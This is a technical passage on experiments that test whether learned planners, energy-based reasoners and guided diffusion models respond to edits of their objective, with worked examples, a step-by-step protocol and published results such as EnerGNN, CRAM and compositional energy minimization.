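Every plan has the same starting state $s_0$, so the last term doesn't affect how the plans rank. The term with the final state $s_H$ can change the ranking, unless all plans end in the same state or the potential is zero wherever they end. For this reason, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero in every terminal state for tasks that finish.

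Some designers use the leftover term deliberately. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues used a planner that could look only a few moves ahead. It had to inspect rocks on a grid, sample the good ones and leave, earning 10 points for each good rock and 10 for leaving. The planner tended to settle for the certain 10 points for leaving. Adding a potential that favored learning about all the rocks first raised its total reward considerably, not counting the shaping reward itself. So for a planner with a short horizon, shaping is a real edit to the objective, with its own predicted change in behavior.

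### Edits with a predicted response

Changing the objective in small steps tests whether the output changes at the right point. In the earlier example with three routes, a planner that optimizes the energy switches routes only when the weight on busy roads passes 1. A network that receives the weight as an input might also switch, but there is no particular reason for it to switch at exactly 1. For smooth energies, small steps change the output only slightly, and random variation can hide the change.

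Reversing the sign of a term usually makes the two predictions differ much more. A network trained to produce short routes, for example, has not been trained to produce long ones. The reversed objective needs a limit, such as "visit each junction at most once". Without one, a van rewarded for every kilometer would drive in circles forever, so there would be no best route to compare with.

Removing a term from the objective can show what the network learned in training. Suppose a van's route planner has an objective that includes a penalty for toll roads. The experimenter deletes the penalty and confirms with a solver that the best route now uses a toll road. If the van still avoids it, the network has probably learned to propose routes without tolls. The test is uninformative if the penalty did not affect the best route before it was deleted.

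If the experimenter forbids the old answer and the output doesn't change, the system has clearly failed to follow the edit. A changed output is weaker evidence, because a simple filter that rejects banned answers would change it too. The experimenter therefore has to compare the output with the new best answer, as in the factory example. An experimenter can also require the answer to include something. Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou required the system to accept the most valuable bid that the best auction result had rejected, which changed about 31 of the 175 decisions on average.

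Unfamiliar objectives matter most when the network receives a description of the objective. A multi-problem routing network such as URS may have learned how the answers vary across its family of problems. An exact optimizer works equally well on a new objective, while a learned response is likely to deteriorate, so a strong response to an unfamiliar objective is good evidence of a loop. A weak response is ambiguous because many loops rely on a learned world model or learned search steps, which can also fail on unfamiliar problems.

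Even a complete response to new costs does not prove that the system searched. Some systems store a *successor representation*, a table of how much time they expect to spend in each future state if they go on behaving as they do now. *Reward Bases* writes the calculation as

$$V = M\,r,$$

where $r$ lists the reward of each state, $M$ is the stored table and $V$ gives the value of starting from each state. After an edit to $r$, one multiplication produces the new values. If the van's table records that turning left at the depot leads over the bridge, a new bridge charge makes the left turn less attractive at once. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, such choices can look like planning even though the system learned the table by simple trial and error.

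The table becomes inaccurate when the possible moves change. If the tunnel's exit closes, $M$ still predicts that the tunnel leads to the customer. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that behavior based on such a table adapts poorly to changed transitions, and that experiments have found the same problem in people.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a human experiment in which participants learn two sequences of three pictures that end in different rewards. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the final pictures, and ask which starting picture the participants now prefer. Either swap makes the other starting picture the better choice. To test a planner the same way, an experimenter can pair a cost edit with a change to the permitted moves that leads to the same new best route. A planner that searches should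 find that route after either edit, while a planner with a stored table should find it only after the cost edit.

### Sending the new objective to one part at a time

In many systems, the loop uses the objective to compare candidates, and the network also receives a description of it as an input, such as a caption or a list of roads to avoid. An edit that changes both the loop's objective and the description cannot show which change affected the output.

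*Discovering Agents* (2022) draws a related distinction in causal models between interventions that agents know about before they choose a policy and interventions made afterwards, to which they cannot adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where an agent takes only some of the interventions into account. Applying this distinction here gives a two-by-two experiment in which the loop and the network each get either the old or the new objective.

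The numbers below are invented. They show the share of routes that avoid the bridge, on problems where an exact solver confirmed that the best route moves from the bridge to a detour.

| New objective given to | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Loop only | 95% | 4% | 6% |
| Network's inputs only | 3% | 93% | 9% |
| Both | 97% | 94% | 91% |

All three planners respond well when both parts get the new objective, so the top and bottom rows alone would not distinguish them. Planner A follows whatever objective its loop receives, while Planner B follows its network and its loop contributes almost nothing. The conflict edit, shown in the "loop only" row, separates these two planners most clearly.

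Planner C rarely chooses a detour unless both the network's description and the loop's objective are changed. When the network has the old description, it proposes almost nothing but bridge routes, so the loop usually has no detour to choose. When the network has the new description but the loop keeps the old objective, the proposals include detours, but the loop still usually picks a bridge route. The experimenter can measure this dependence by taking the effect of the loop's edit when the network has the new description and subtracting its effect when the network has the old one. The difference is $(91 - 9) - (6 - 2) = 78$ percentage points for Planner C, 1 for Planner A, and $-1$ for Planner B.

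The result can also be strongly negative. In the earlier three-step loop, which starts from the network's guess, suppose that a network given the new objective guesses the new optimum, 0.5, instead of 2. The response ratio is 49% with the edit in the loop only, 73% with it in the network only, and 100% with both. The network's share is larger because the old objective curves only half as much as the edited one, so the loop pulls the output back toward 2 slowly. The result is $(100 - 73) - (49 - 0) = -22$. Either part can produce much of the response without the other, so it would be a mistake to name one of them as the deciding part.

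A conflict edit can inadvertently give the network information about the new objective. The networks that Häusner and colleagues built receive the objective's gradient at every step, so any edit to the loop reaches the network too. The experimenter should log everything the network receives and check that the old description was the only one it had. A conflict may also be unlike anything in the network's training. If a network has only seen partial routes that suit its description, a half-finished detour under a "shortest route" label could produce a poor proposal, and the response would understate the loop's influence. If the network has no input that describes the objective, only the "neither" and "loop only" rows apply.

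### No learning between the edit and the measurement

Animal experiments show why the system must not learn from the edited objective before the measurement. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned one group to dislike the food they had earned and a control group to dislike the other food. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it, the first group pressed less than the control group.

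The control group rules out the possibility that acquiring an aversion makes rats press less in general. In later tests, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. For an AI system, the equivalent control is an edit as large as the real one but irrelevant to the answer, such as a change to the price of a road on the far side of the city.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that food during the test would have allowed new learning. Freezing a network's weights prevents this in the network, but the rest of the system may still learn. It might keep a memory of earlier runs, reuse cached results or start each search from the last answer. The experimenter has to clear any such stored data between runs.

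The amount of training can matter too. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice described earlier, which pressed less for the devalued flavor, had spent only two days on the final training schedule. A second group spent seven days on it and pressed about equally for both flavors. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that a reward arrived every 20 seconds unless a press postponed it. The mice with more training pressed more and earned fewer rewards. By analogy, an experimenter could test saved copies of a network from several stages of training to see whether the loop's influence shrinks as training continues.

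The effect of overtraining is much less reliable in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce it. In one experiment, participants cut their responses by 74% for devalued outcomes and 2% for valued ones, and the results did not differ significantly between brief and extended training.

In similar studies, some participants kept responding for food they had supposedly had enough of, and researchers took this as a sign of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food. They replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 participants behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responses were more common where the devaluation had been less effective. They found the same relationship in data from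 two earlier studies. An edit to an AI system can also fail unnoticed, for instance if the loop reads an old copy of a settings file. The experimenter should check in every run that the loop used the edited objective, for example by having it score a fixed candidate whose old and new energies are known.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this kind of experiment into a test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent first learns a task with two end points, worth 4 and 2. The experimenters then cut the 4 to 1 and let the agent discover this only from starting positions near that end point, with a one-way passage that keeps it from seeing anything else. Finally they place it in the middle and measure how much more training it needs before it heads for the other end. The score, called regret, is roughly the number of training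 steps it spends failing.

In a simple grid, a method that learned a model of the world and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of zero, while Sarsa, a method without a model, had a regret of about 15,000. MuZero, a game-playing system that searches with a learned model, was tested on a different task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Its best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. Van Seijen and colleagues judged that MuZero fell well short of ideal planning, even though it searched.

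The old policy may have become part of MuZero's predictions. In the grid, a planner whose model predicted one step at a time had a regret of about 1,700. The regret rose to about 35,000 when the model predicted five steps ahead, so that its predictions depended on the agent's usual behavior in between. The same kind of assumption limits the successor representation.

### Scoring and repetition

A better score on the edited energy is weak evidence that the output has the intended property. A guided image generator, for example, can raise a classifier's score through changes no viewer would notice. The experimenter therefore needs a second measure that the loop does not optimize, such as human ratings or a separately trained classifier. Eck and colleagues similarly scored their planner on the original reward, without the shaping. Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou scored their outputs on the original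 problem's objective instead of the learned energy their solver minimized.

The energy is still worth recording. If the energy improves but the independent measure does not, the loop is optimizing a poor description of the property. If neither improves, the loop may not be optimizing at all.

Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much outputs vary without an edit. If a score has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, the difference in mean scores between 25 edited runs and 25 unedited ones has a standard error of 2.8 points. Using the same seeds for both sets can reduce the standard error, which falls to 1.3 points if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8. The pairing no longer works if the edit changes how many random numbers the loop draws, because the later draws then don't match.

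The loop's settings need the same treatment as seeds. In the hill-climbing task, raising the random exploration in MuZero's search from 0.1 to 0.2 cut its regret from about 5,900 to 2,200, a larger difference than many edits would produce.

### Protocol

1. Trace every route by which the objective enters the system, including the loop, the network's inputs, stopping rules and stored results.
2. Freeze the weights, and clear memories, caches and saved starting points before each run.
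3. Choose problems small enough for brute force or an exact solver. For each edit, write down in advance what each explanation predicts, and keep the problems where the optimum moves. Use the others as additional null cases.
4. Run the unedited system on many seeds to measure its ordinary variation.
5. Run null edits that suit the type of loop, plus a control edit to something irrelevant.
6. Run the real edits with the same seeds. Include a series of small steps, at least one newly forbidden answer and at least one objective unlike those in training. For a planner, pair a cost edit with a change to the permitted moves.
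7. If the network receives a description of the objective, run all four cells of the two-by-two design.
8. In every run, confirm that the loop used the edited objective, and save the network's proposals and the output at several step counts.
9. Compare each output with the exact solution, using the response ratio, the edited energy and an independent measure. Count only the response that exceeds the response to null edits.

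| Edit | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added to the total | How much the output moves for irrelevant reasons | Triggers a fixed stopping threshold, or changes the best answer if added to each step |
| Positive rescaling | Whether the loop behaves like a minimizer or a sampler | Moves the output of a minimizer that has not finished |
| Potential-based shaping | Whether a planner compares whole plans | Stops being null with a short horizon or a nonzero potential at the end |
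| Small steps in a weight | Whether the output changes at the predicted point | The optimum may not move, or may move less than the random variation |
| Sign reversal | Whether the output follows an objective opposed to training | The reversed objective may have no best answer |
| Removed term | Which preferences the network has absorbed | Has no effect if the term did not influence the old answer |
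| Newly forbidden or forced answer | Whether the system reorganizes its answer | A simple filter or patch also changes the output |
| Objective unlike those in training | Whether the response goes beyond a learned family of problems | Learned parts of a working loop may fail |
| Changed moves, paired with a cost edit | Whether a planner searches or uses stored predictions | The planner's world model may not include the change |
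| Conflict edit | Whether the loop can override the network | The edit may leak to the network, or the mismatch may confuse it |

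## What happens when constraints or energy terms are changed?

In the closest published match to this protocol, Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou edited the constraints of EnerGNN, their planner for factories and auctions. After most edits, EnerGNN's answers stayed very close to the optimum. Two other systems, which use a network's predictions to restrict the solver's search, did much worse on the same edits.

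### Closing factories and rejecting bids

The factory problem comes from a cancer treatment in which a clinic collects a patient's immune cells, a factory modifies them, and a hospital returns them to the patient. A plan specifies which of 16 candidate factories to open, and a conventional solver then schedules every patient's shipments. EnerGNN's energy is a learned estimate of how good the schedule will be for a given set of open factories. Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou trained it on 800 problems, each with 160 candidate plans that a solver had already evaluated.

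Unlike most learned energies, this one has a form that lets a solver find its exact minimum. A first network reads the problem once and gives each factory a fixed list of numbers. For any plan, EnerGNN adds up the lists of the open factories and feeds the total, with a few other features, to a second network with 32 hidden units, which outputs the energy. Each hidden unit computes $h = \max(0, a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. A mixed-integer solver works with linear inequalities and with variables that must be whole numbers, so each unit has to take that form. Suppose $a$ always lies between $-3$ and $5$. One variable $z$, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

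$$h \ge a, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le a + 3(1 - z), \qquad h \le 5z.$$

If $a = 2$, $z$ must be 1, because $z = 0$ would require $h$ to be at least 2 and at most 0. This leaves $h = 2$. If $a = -1$, $z$ must be 0, because $z = 1$ would require $h$ to be at least 0 and at most $-1$. This leaves $h = 0$. Once every unit is written this way, the learned energy becomes part of an ordinary optimization problem. A solver that runs to completion proves that no permitted plan has a lower energy than the one it returns.

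The written constraints require, for example, that the open factories have enough total capacity. To close a factory, the experimenters added a constraint fixing its decision at "no". This is a conflict edit because the solver then had the new problem while the first network's output still described the old one.

Across 1,092 cases, they closed one, two or three of the factories open in the best plan. Closing three removed an average of 62% of the plan's open factories. In the auction, each bid offers a price for a bundle of items, and no item can go to two bidders. They banned 5, 10 or 15 of the winning bids, in 1,100 cases each. In another 100 cases, they forced the system to accept the most valuable losing bid.

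For comparison, they built their own versions of two earlier methods, Neural Diving and ConPaS. In both, a network predicts how likely each decision is to be "yes" in a good plan, and the solver minimizes the true cost instead of a learned energy. Neural Diving fixes the decisions predicted with high confidence, lets the solver choose the rest, and repeats this several times with different random draws. ConPaS leaves the decisions to the solver but limits how many may differ from the network's predictions. For the factories, the eight the network ranks lowest must stay closed and the two it ranks highest must open, with at most one exception.

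The last three columns of this table give the share of answers within 1% of the optimum for the edited problem.

| Edit | Decisions that change in the best answer | EnerGNN | Neural Diving | ConPaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, no edit | none | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Close 1 | 3.8 of 16 | 96% | 40% | 87% |
| Close 2 | 5.3 of 16 | 93% | 25% | 78% |
| Close 3 | 6.3 of 16 | 91% | 20% | 70% |
| Auction, no edit | none | 95% | 5% | 65% |
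| Ban 5 winning bids | 35 of 175 | 93% | 10% | 54% |
| Ban 10 | 39 of 175 | 95% | 5% | 41% |
| Ban 15 | 41 of 175 | 96% | 4% | 38% |
| Force in 1 losing bid | 31 of 175 | 99% | 17% | 57% |

Neural Diving was rarely within 1% of the optimum in the auction even before any edit, so its low scores there do not show that it responds weakly to the edits. It declined much more clearly on the factory problem, where it found a workable plan in only 49% of cases with three factories closed, compared with 100% before the edits. EnerGNN always found a workable plan, but its average gap from the optimum rose from 0.05% without an edit to 0.21% with one factory closed and 0.45% with three.

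Neural Diving's average gap of 2.99% with one factory closed overstates its performance, because it found no workable plan in about 10% of those cases and the average probably leaves them out. Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou's stated rule counts each failure as a gap of 100%, which would put the average above 10%.

All of EnerGNN's plans were workable because the solver enforces the constraints, so this result is not evidence of learning. The solver also returns the plan with the lowest learned energy, so if that energy counts as the objective, the response ratio is 100% by construction. The experiment therefore tests whether the learned energy still ranks plans correctly once the best ones are unavailable.

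Adding constraints at test time can widen the gap between the solver's plans and the optimum. When the experimenters forced one particular factory open in every test problem, the average gap was 1.75%. Forcing two factories open and closing two others raised it to 4.83%, with only 54% of plans within 1% of the optimum. The solver still minimized the learned energy, so the error must come from the energy. This is likely because good plans seldom use those factories, so the training data would have contained few good examples of plans that do. Someone who looked only at the gap might wrongly conclude that the solver had ignored the new constraints.

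All of these edits narrow the choice of plans. Lifting a constraint would be a harder test, because training raises the energy of plans that break the constraints, and a plan's energy might stay high after an edit makes it legal. Another result suggests that it is better to write constraints explicitly than to train the energy to enforce them. When Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou trained the auction energy to give every forbidden outcome a higher value than every permitted one, its average gap rose from 0.20% to 3.96%.

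### What did the other networks receive?

Neural Diving and ConPaS did worse because their networks' predictions excluded better answers from the search, even though their solvers had the correct objective and constraints. Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou do not specify whether the networks received a description of the edited problem, which affects how the result should be interpreted.

If the networks had only the old description, all three systems faced the same conflict edit. Neural Diving could then have fixed a closed factory as open, which no plan can satisfy, or fixed the factory that would naturally replace it as closed. If the networks had the new description, they must have predicted poorly on an unfamiliar problem.

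The experimenters' setup of ConPaS suggests that its network had the old description. The method usually allows no exceptions to its predictions about which bids will lose. The experimenters allowed up to three because the edits could make some low-ranked bids necessary. An up-to-date ranking would have less need for these exceptions. Without them, ConPaS had an average gap of 6.23%. Rerunning the comparison with both the old and the new description, as in the two-by-two design, would settle the question.

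Loosening the restrictions on the search improves the response but takes longer. On the unedited factory problem, ConPaS needed an average of 3,404 seconds, nearly as long as a solver with no network. Neural Diving needed 398 seconds and EnerGNN 214. EnerGNN is fast for a different reason. It picks the factories before scheduling starts, so the scheduling problem includes only those factories.

### Adding copies of a learned term

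The energy terms that an experimenter adds can be learned. Dai and Du describe a general method that learns one energy for each kind of constraint and sums the ones a new problem needs. A larger problem needs more terms, but of the same kinds, so the training data have to cover the kinds of constraints but not their combinations.

*Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (Oarga and Du, 2025) adds constraints at test time in the eight-queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. Oarga and Du trained a network on the rows of a single solved board to give valid rows low energy. At test time, they applied the same network to every row, column and diagonal and minimized the sum. Of 100 boards generated this way, 97 were valid. The best earlier solver they tested, also trained on one solved board, produced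 41 valid boards.

For this test, the comparison with 41 matters less than a comparison with a system that ignores the column and diagonal terms. Such a system would follow only the row terms and put one queen at a random place in each row. Of the $8^8$ (about 16.8 million) possible boards, 92 are valid, so it would succeed about once in 180,000 attempts. The column and diagonal terms must therefore have had a very large effect.

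Part of that effect could come from the last step, in which a simple rule turns the network's output into a board by placing queens one at a time until two conflict. This rule contains the puzzle's constraints. But Oarga and Du got few valid boards when they used the same rule with weaker search methods, so the rule cannot explain the result by itself.

Those weaker methods show that a poor sampler can make an objective look unable to steer outputs when it can. On a smaller puzzle with four queens, ordinary reverse diffusion, the standard step-by-step removal of noise, produced 12 valid boards out of 100 from the same kind of summed energy. Four other standard samplers produced between 5 and 11. Oarga and Du's method, Parallel Energy Minimization, produced 99. It starts with several random boards and, at each step, copies those with low energy, drops those with high energy, adds noise and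 moves each board toward lower energy. Adding many terms creates many shallow low points in the energy where boards get stuck, and the copying moves the search away from those boards.

Extra attempts alone would not explain the difference. The method used eight boards at once, but eight separate runs of reverse diffusion, each with a 12% chance of success, would produce at least one valid board only about 64% of the time.

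On the full eight-queens puzzle, eight boards were no longer enough. The method produced 9 valid results out of 100 with eight boards at once, 87 with 128, and 97 with 1,024. The weights and the energy were the same throughout. As with the step counts in the earlier worked example, an experimenter who tried only the smallest setting would have seen almost no response and might have blamed the network.

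The search also changed the effect of an added term in Fast T2T, one of the earlier solvers. With five denoising steps and five search steps, adding a penalty for conflicts raised the number of valid boards from 20 to 41. With one step of each, the number fell from 21 to 12. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the improvement seen with more steps did not appear.

Oarga and Du also tested logic problems. Each problem has 20 true-or-false variables and 91 clauses, such as a requirement that A is true, B is false or C is true. They trained a network on single clauses, then summed its energy over all the clauses in a problem. This solved 57 of 100 problems, about the same as the best earlier solver's 58. Their headline result, 91 solved, came after they trained the summed energy further on complete problems. That training changed the weights, so only the 57 shows how outputs respond to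 an edit with fixed weights.

That 57 also understates how closely the outputs followed the objective, because it counts only perfect answers. Without the extra training, the answers still satisfied 99.5% of the clauses, leaving an average of less than half a clause unsatisfied per problem.

The weakest results came from graph coloring, where the system must give connected points different colors. The system could use as many colors as each graph needs, so a perfect optimizer would leave no conflicts. On one family of large graphs, minimizing the summed energy left an average of 59 conflicts, slightly more than the 55 left by a network trained to color whole graphs. On a standard set of graphs, raising the number of parallel candidates from 8 to 1,024 reduced the conflicts only from 15 to 8.

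Either the search or the learned energy could be at fault here. An experimenter can tell which by comparing the energy of a correct coloring with that of the system's output. If the correct coloring has lower energy, the search failed to find a better answer. If it has higher energy, the learned energy ranks the two answers wrongly, and more search will not help.

A summed energy also makes it easy to remove a rule. Without the diagonal terms, the queens puzzle only requires one queen in each row and column. There are 40,320 such boards, and a sampler that drew evenly from them would produce a valid eight-queens board 0.2% of the time. If the system still produced valid boards at close to the old rate, something other than the written sum would have to be enforcing the diagonal rule. Oarga and Du do not report this edit. An experimenter would also have to remove diagonals from the rule that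 places the queens.

### Which learned energies can be edited?

To edit one rule in a learned energy, an experimenter has to know which part of the energy represents it. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, built a model called CRAM in which this is easy to see. For a completed Sudoku board $x$, its energy is

$$E(x) = \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \sum_i B_i(x_i).$$

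Here $x_i$ is the digit in cell $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the energy of a pair of digits in cells $i$ and $j$, and $B_i$ is the energy of a single digit in cell $i$. Training lowers the energy of solved boards relative to boards that differ from them in one cell. The model received 1,000 solved puzzles but no information about which cells form rows, columns or boxes. After 42 milliseconds of training, a search that changes one cell at a time solved 99.996% of the test puzzles using these energies.

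Hoover and colleagues could read the rules of Sudoku from the learned penalties. In every training run, the penalties for equal digits applied to exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box.

An experimenter could therefore add a rule by hand. In diagonal Sudoku, each of the two long diagonals must also contain every digit once. Each diagonal has 36 pairs of cells, and 9 of those already share a box, so the new rule needs costs on 54 more pairs. The learned costs on those pairs are zero, so the edit would not change any cost that encodes an existing rule. A board that satisfied the new rule would have the same energy as before, so the search could still stop once the energy fell below the same fixed threshold. If no board satisfied all the rules, the search would never reach the threshold and would use up its budget.

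Hoover and colleagues came closest to editing the objective when they replaced the learned energy with one they set by hand from the rules. With the same search, the hand-set energy solved every Sudoku in the test set and used about 19 times less computation. The search can therefore run on an energy that was not learned. But this replacement hardly changes the objective, because both energies represent the same rules and have the same correct answers. The diagonal rule would be a stronger test because it can change which answer is correct.

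Even a readable energy can lead to a wrong prediction if the experimenter assumes that the loop finds its minimum. CRAM also solved all 1,000 of its test mazes, each of which has a single path from start to goal. Its search starts with every open cell marked as part of the path and removes dead ends one cell at a time until only the correct path remains. In all the mazes that Hoover and colleagues used for development, marking no cells had a lower energy than marking the correct path. An exact optimizer would therefore return the wrong answer, while CRAM's search stops at the correct path because of where it starts. To predict the effect of an edit, an experimenter should use an independent program to run the same search on the edited energy, rather than an exact optimizer.

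Energy terms on pairs of cells are easy to read partly because the puzzles are simple. CRAM solved none of the harder mazes with loops, where the correct path depends on distances to the goal, which the pairwise energy cannot store. Hoover and colleagues then added a hidden layer designed to hold something like distance, and the extended model solved 99.9%. They describe learning such quantities without knowing the task in advance as an open research problem.

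Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformers have no separate rules to edit, but an experimenter can still add a term to the energy. In a language model, for example, the prediction is a set of probabilities for the next word, so an extra term could penalize the probability of one particular word.

The response to an added energy term could be hard to interpret, because training shapes the energy and the path of the search together. Gladstone and colleagues train the network by running the descent and adjusting the weights according to where it ends. They also vary the step size at random during training. On text unlike the training data, running more steps improved predictions by about 7% in the full model but worsened them by about 1% in a model trained without this variation. The second model's energy seems to have been useful mainly along the search paths used in training. A new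 term would push the search off those paths, so a poor result might reflect how the energy behaves away from them more than any failure to follow the edit.

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024) presents a related system, IRED, which descends a sequence of energies instead of one. Each energy corresponds to a different amount of added noise. An experimenter would have to decide how to add a term to each one. Adding it only to the last energy might be too late, because the search may already have settled near the old answer.

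*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) trains energies that are even harder to edit. The loop adjusts a hidden state made up of 256 numbers for each Sudoku cell, and a separate layer converts the final state into digits. The energy is a sum with one term per cell, but each term depends on all the other cells, so no term corresponds to a rule such as "no repeated digit in this row".

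An experimenter could still convert the hidden state into digit probabilities at each step, score those, and add the score to the energy. The score's gradient would pass back through the conversion to the hidden state. But the loop's settings suit the learned energy. Each step is 250 times the gradient, and the loop stops early when the gradient's overall size falls below 0.2. A hand-written term of ordinary size could overwhelm the learned energy or keep the loop from stopping early. The experimenter would have to try a range of weights for the added term before interpreting a weak or strong response.

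### Replacing energy descent with a learned update

Chen and colleagues tested the importance of their energy by training a second system without it, rather than by editing the energy. In the second system, a network outputs the next hidden state directly. Accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. The two systems were about the same size and their training was otherwise similar, so this is a reasonable test of whether energy descent helps within their design.

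The drop in performance between the two systems is weaker evidence about what determines the first system's answers than an edit to its objective would be. The two systems have different weights and were trained with different kinds of updates. The drop shows that one training recipe produced a better Sudoku solver than the other. Editing the objective while keeping one system's weights fixed would show whether its answers depend on that objective.

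Other results in the same paper show that such comparisons depend strongly on how the systems are built and trained. When Chen and colleagues kept the energy but removed the part of training that rewards settling on correct answers, accuracy fell even further, to 45.32%. They also list published results of 87.4% and 97.9% for two other systems with directly learned updates, so 60% is far from the best this approach can do. They ran each of these ablations only once, and a different random seed could change the numbers somewhat.

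Two other findings are closer to the test because they concern a single trained system. Accuracy rose as the loop ran for more steps than in training. It also rose from 99.4% to 99.9% when the system made five attempts and kept the one with the lowest energy. Lower energy is therefore associated with better answers, but neither result shows what would happen if the energy terms were changed.

A simple example shows why a system can descend an energy and still get its answer from a network. Suppose a network computes an answer $g(x)$ in one pass, and the energy is

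$$E(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

Gradient descent on this energy reaches $g(x)$, in a single step if the step size is 1. The loop does minimize the energy, but the network has already computed the answer. Adding a term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - b \rVert^2$ moves the minimum to halfway between $g(x)$ and $b$, and the loop would follow it exactly. Its response ratio would be 100%, the same as for an energy that represents the rules of the problem.

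Diagonal Sudoku could distinguish these two kinds of energy. The experimenter would choose a puzzle with several ordinary solutions, only one of which also satisfies the diagonal rule, and apply the edit in cases where the unedited system returned one of the others. An energy that represents the rules should lead to the solution that satisfies them all. An energy that only measures distance from a remembered answer would favor repairing the diagonals by changing as few cells as possible, even if that put repeated digits in the rows and columns.

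## What happens when the guidance weight or the guiding function is changed?

The guidance weight is one of the easiest parts of a stated objective to edit, and raising it visibly changes a generator's images. In the most common kind of guidance, this is weak evidence that a written objective determines the content, because the trained network sets the direction of the guidance and the weight sets only its strength. Replacing the guiding function is a better test, though it can mislead if the same function both guides and scores the images.

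### One denoising step

During training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats one step many times. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, give the step as

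$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction, $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that one training step adds, $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and $z$ is fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. The step removes a little of the predicted noise, rescales the picture and adds a smaller amount of new noise. A sampler known as DDPM works this way. Another, DDIM, sets $\sigma_t$ to zero, so the starting noise alone determines where the steps lead.

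The same prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Early in the process, this estimate is a blurry average of all the images the noisy picture could still become. Guidance changes the step but not the network's weights.

### Three kinds of guidance

*Classifier guidance* uses a second network, trained to recognize labels in noisy images. The gradient of its log-probability for a label $y$ points toward pictures that fit the label better, and the sampler adds a multiple of that gradient to each step:

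$$w\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

Changing the guidance weight $w$ tests whether the sampler follows the classifier, but changing the classifier's target label $y$ is more informative. For example, changing $y$ from "van" to "bus" is a conflict edit if the generator's own inputs contain no label or still contain the old one.

*Classifier-free guidance* needs no second network. The generator makes two predictions at every step, one with the caption and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

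$$\hat\epsilon_w = \hat\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

On this scale, $w = 1$ is ordinary generation from a caption. (The earlier formula starts from 0, so a weight of 7 here is 6 there.) At $w = 1$ the unconditional prediction cancels out, and a generator with the caption "red van" still draws red vans. A weight of 7 multiplies the network's response to the caption by seven. If the images change, the loop is applying the multiplier. But this change does not show that a written objective chose the content, because the formula contains nothing about vans or the color red.

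*Training-free guidance* uses an outside loss $\ell$ that works on finished images. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image, computes the loss on that estimate, and moves the noisy image along

$$-w\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\bigl(f(\hat x_0),\,y\bigr),$$

where $f$ is usually an off-the-shelf network and $y$ is the target. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats classifier guidance as the special case in which the loss comes from a classifier trained on noisy images.

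| Kind of guidance | Source of the direction | What a response to $w$ shows | A more informative edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A second network | The sampler follows the classifier | Change the label but not the generator's inputs |
| Classifier-free | The generator itself | The loop amplifies the network's response to the caption | Compare with $w = 1$, where the network acts alone |
| Training-free | Any differentiable function of the finished image | The sampler follows an outside loss | Replace the loss or reverse its sign |

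The clearest test of a written objective in this family uses a loss without a neural network. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) guided a generator that turns text such as "jogging" into human movement. Their loss was the squared distance between the person's final position and a target, plus a penalty for coming too close to an obstacle. For jogging, guidance reduced the distance term from 144.84 to 2.93, while a score for how well the movement matched the text hardly changed (61.72 without guidance and 60.03 with it).

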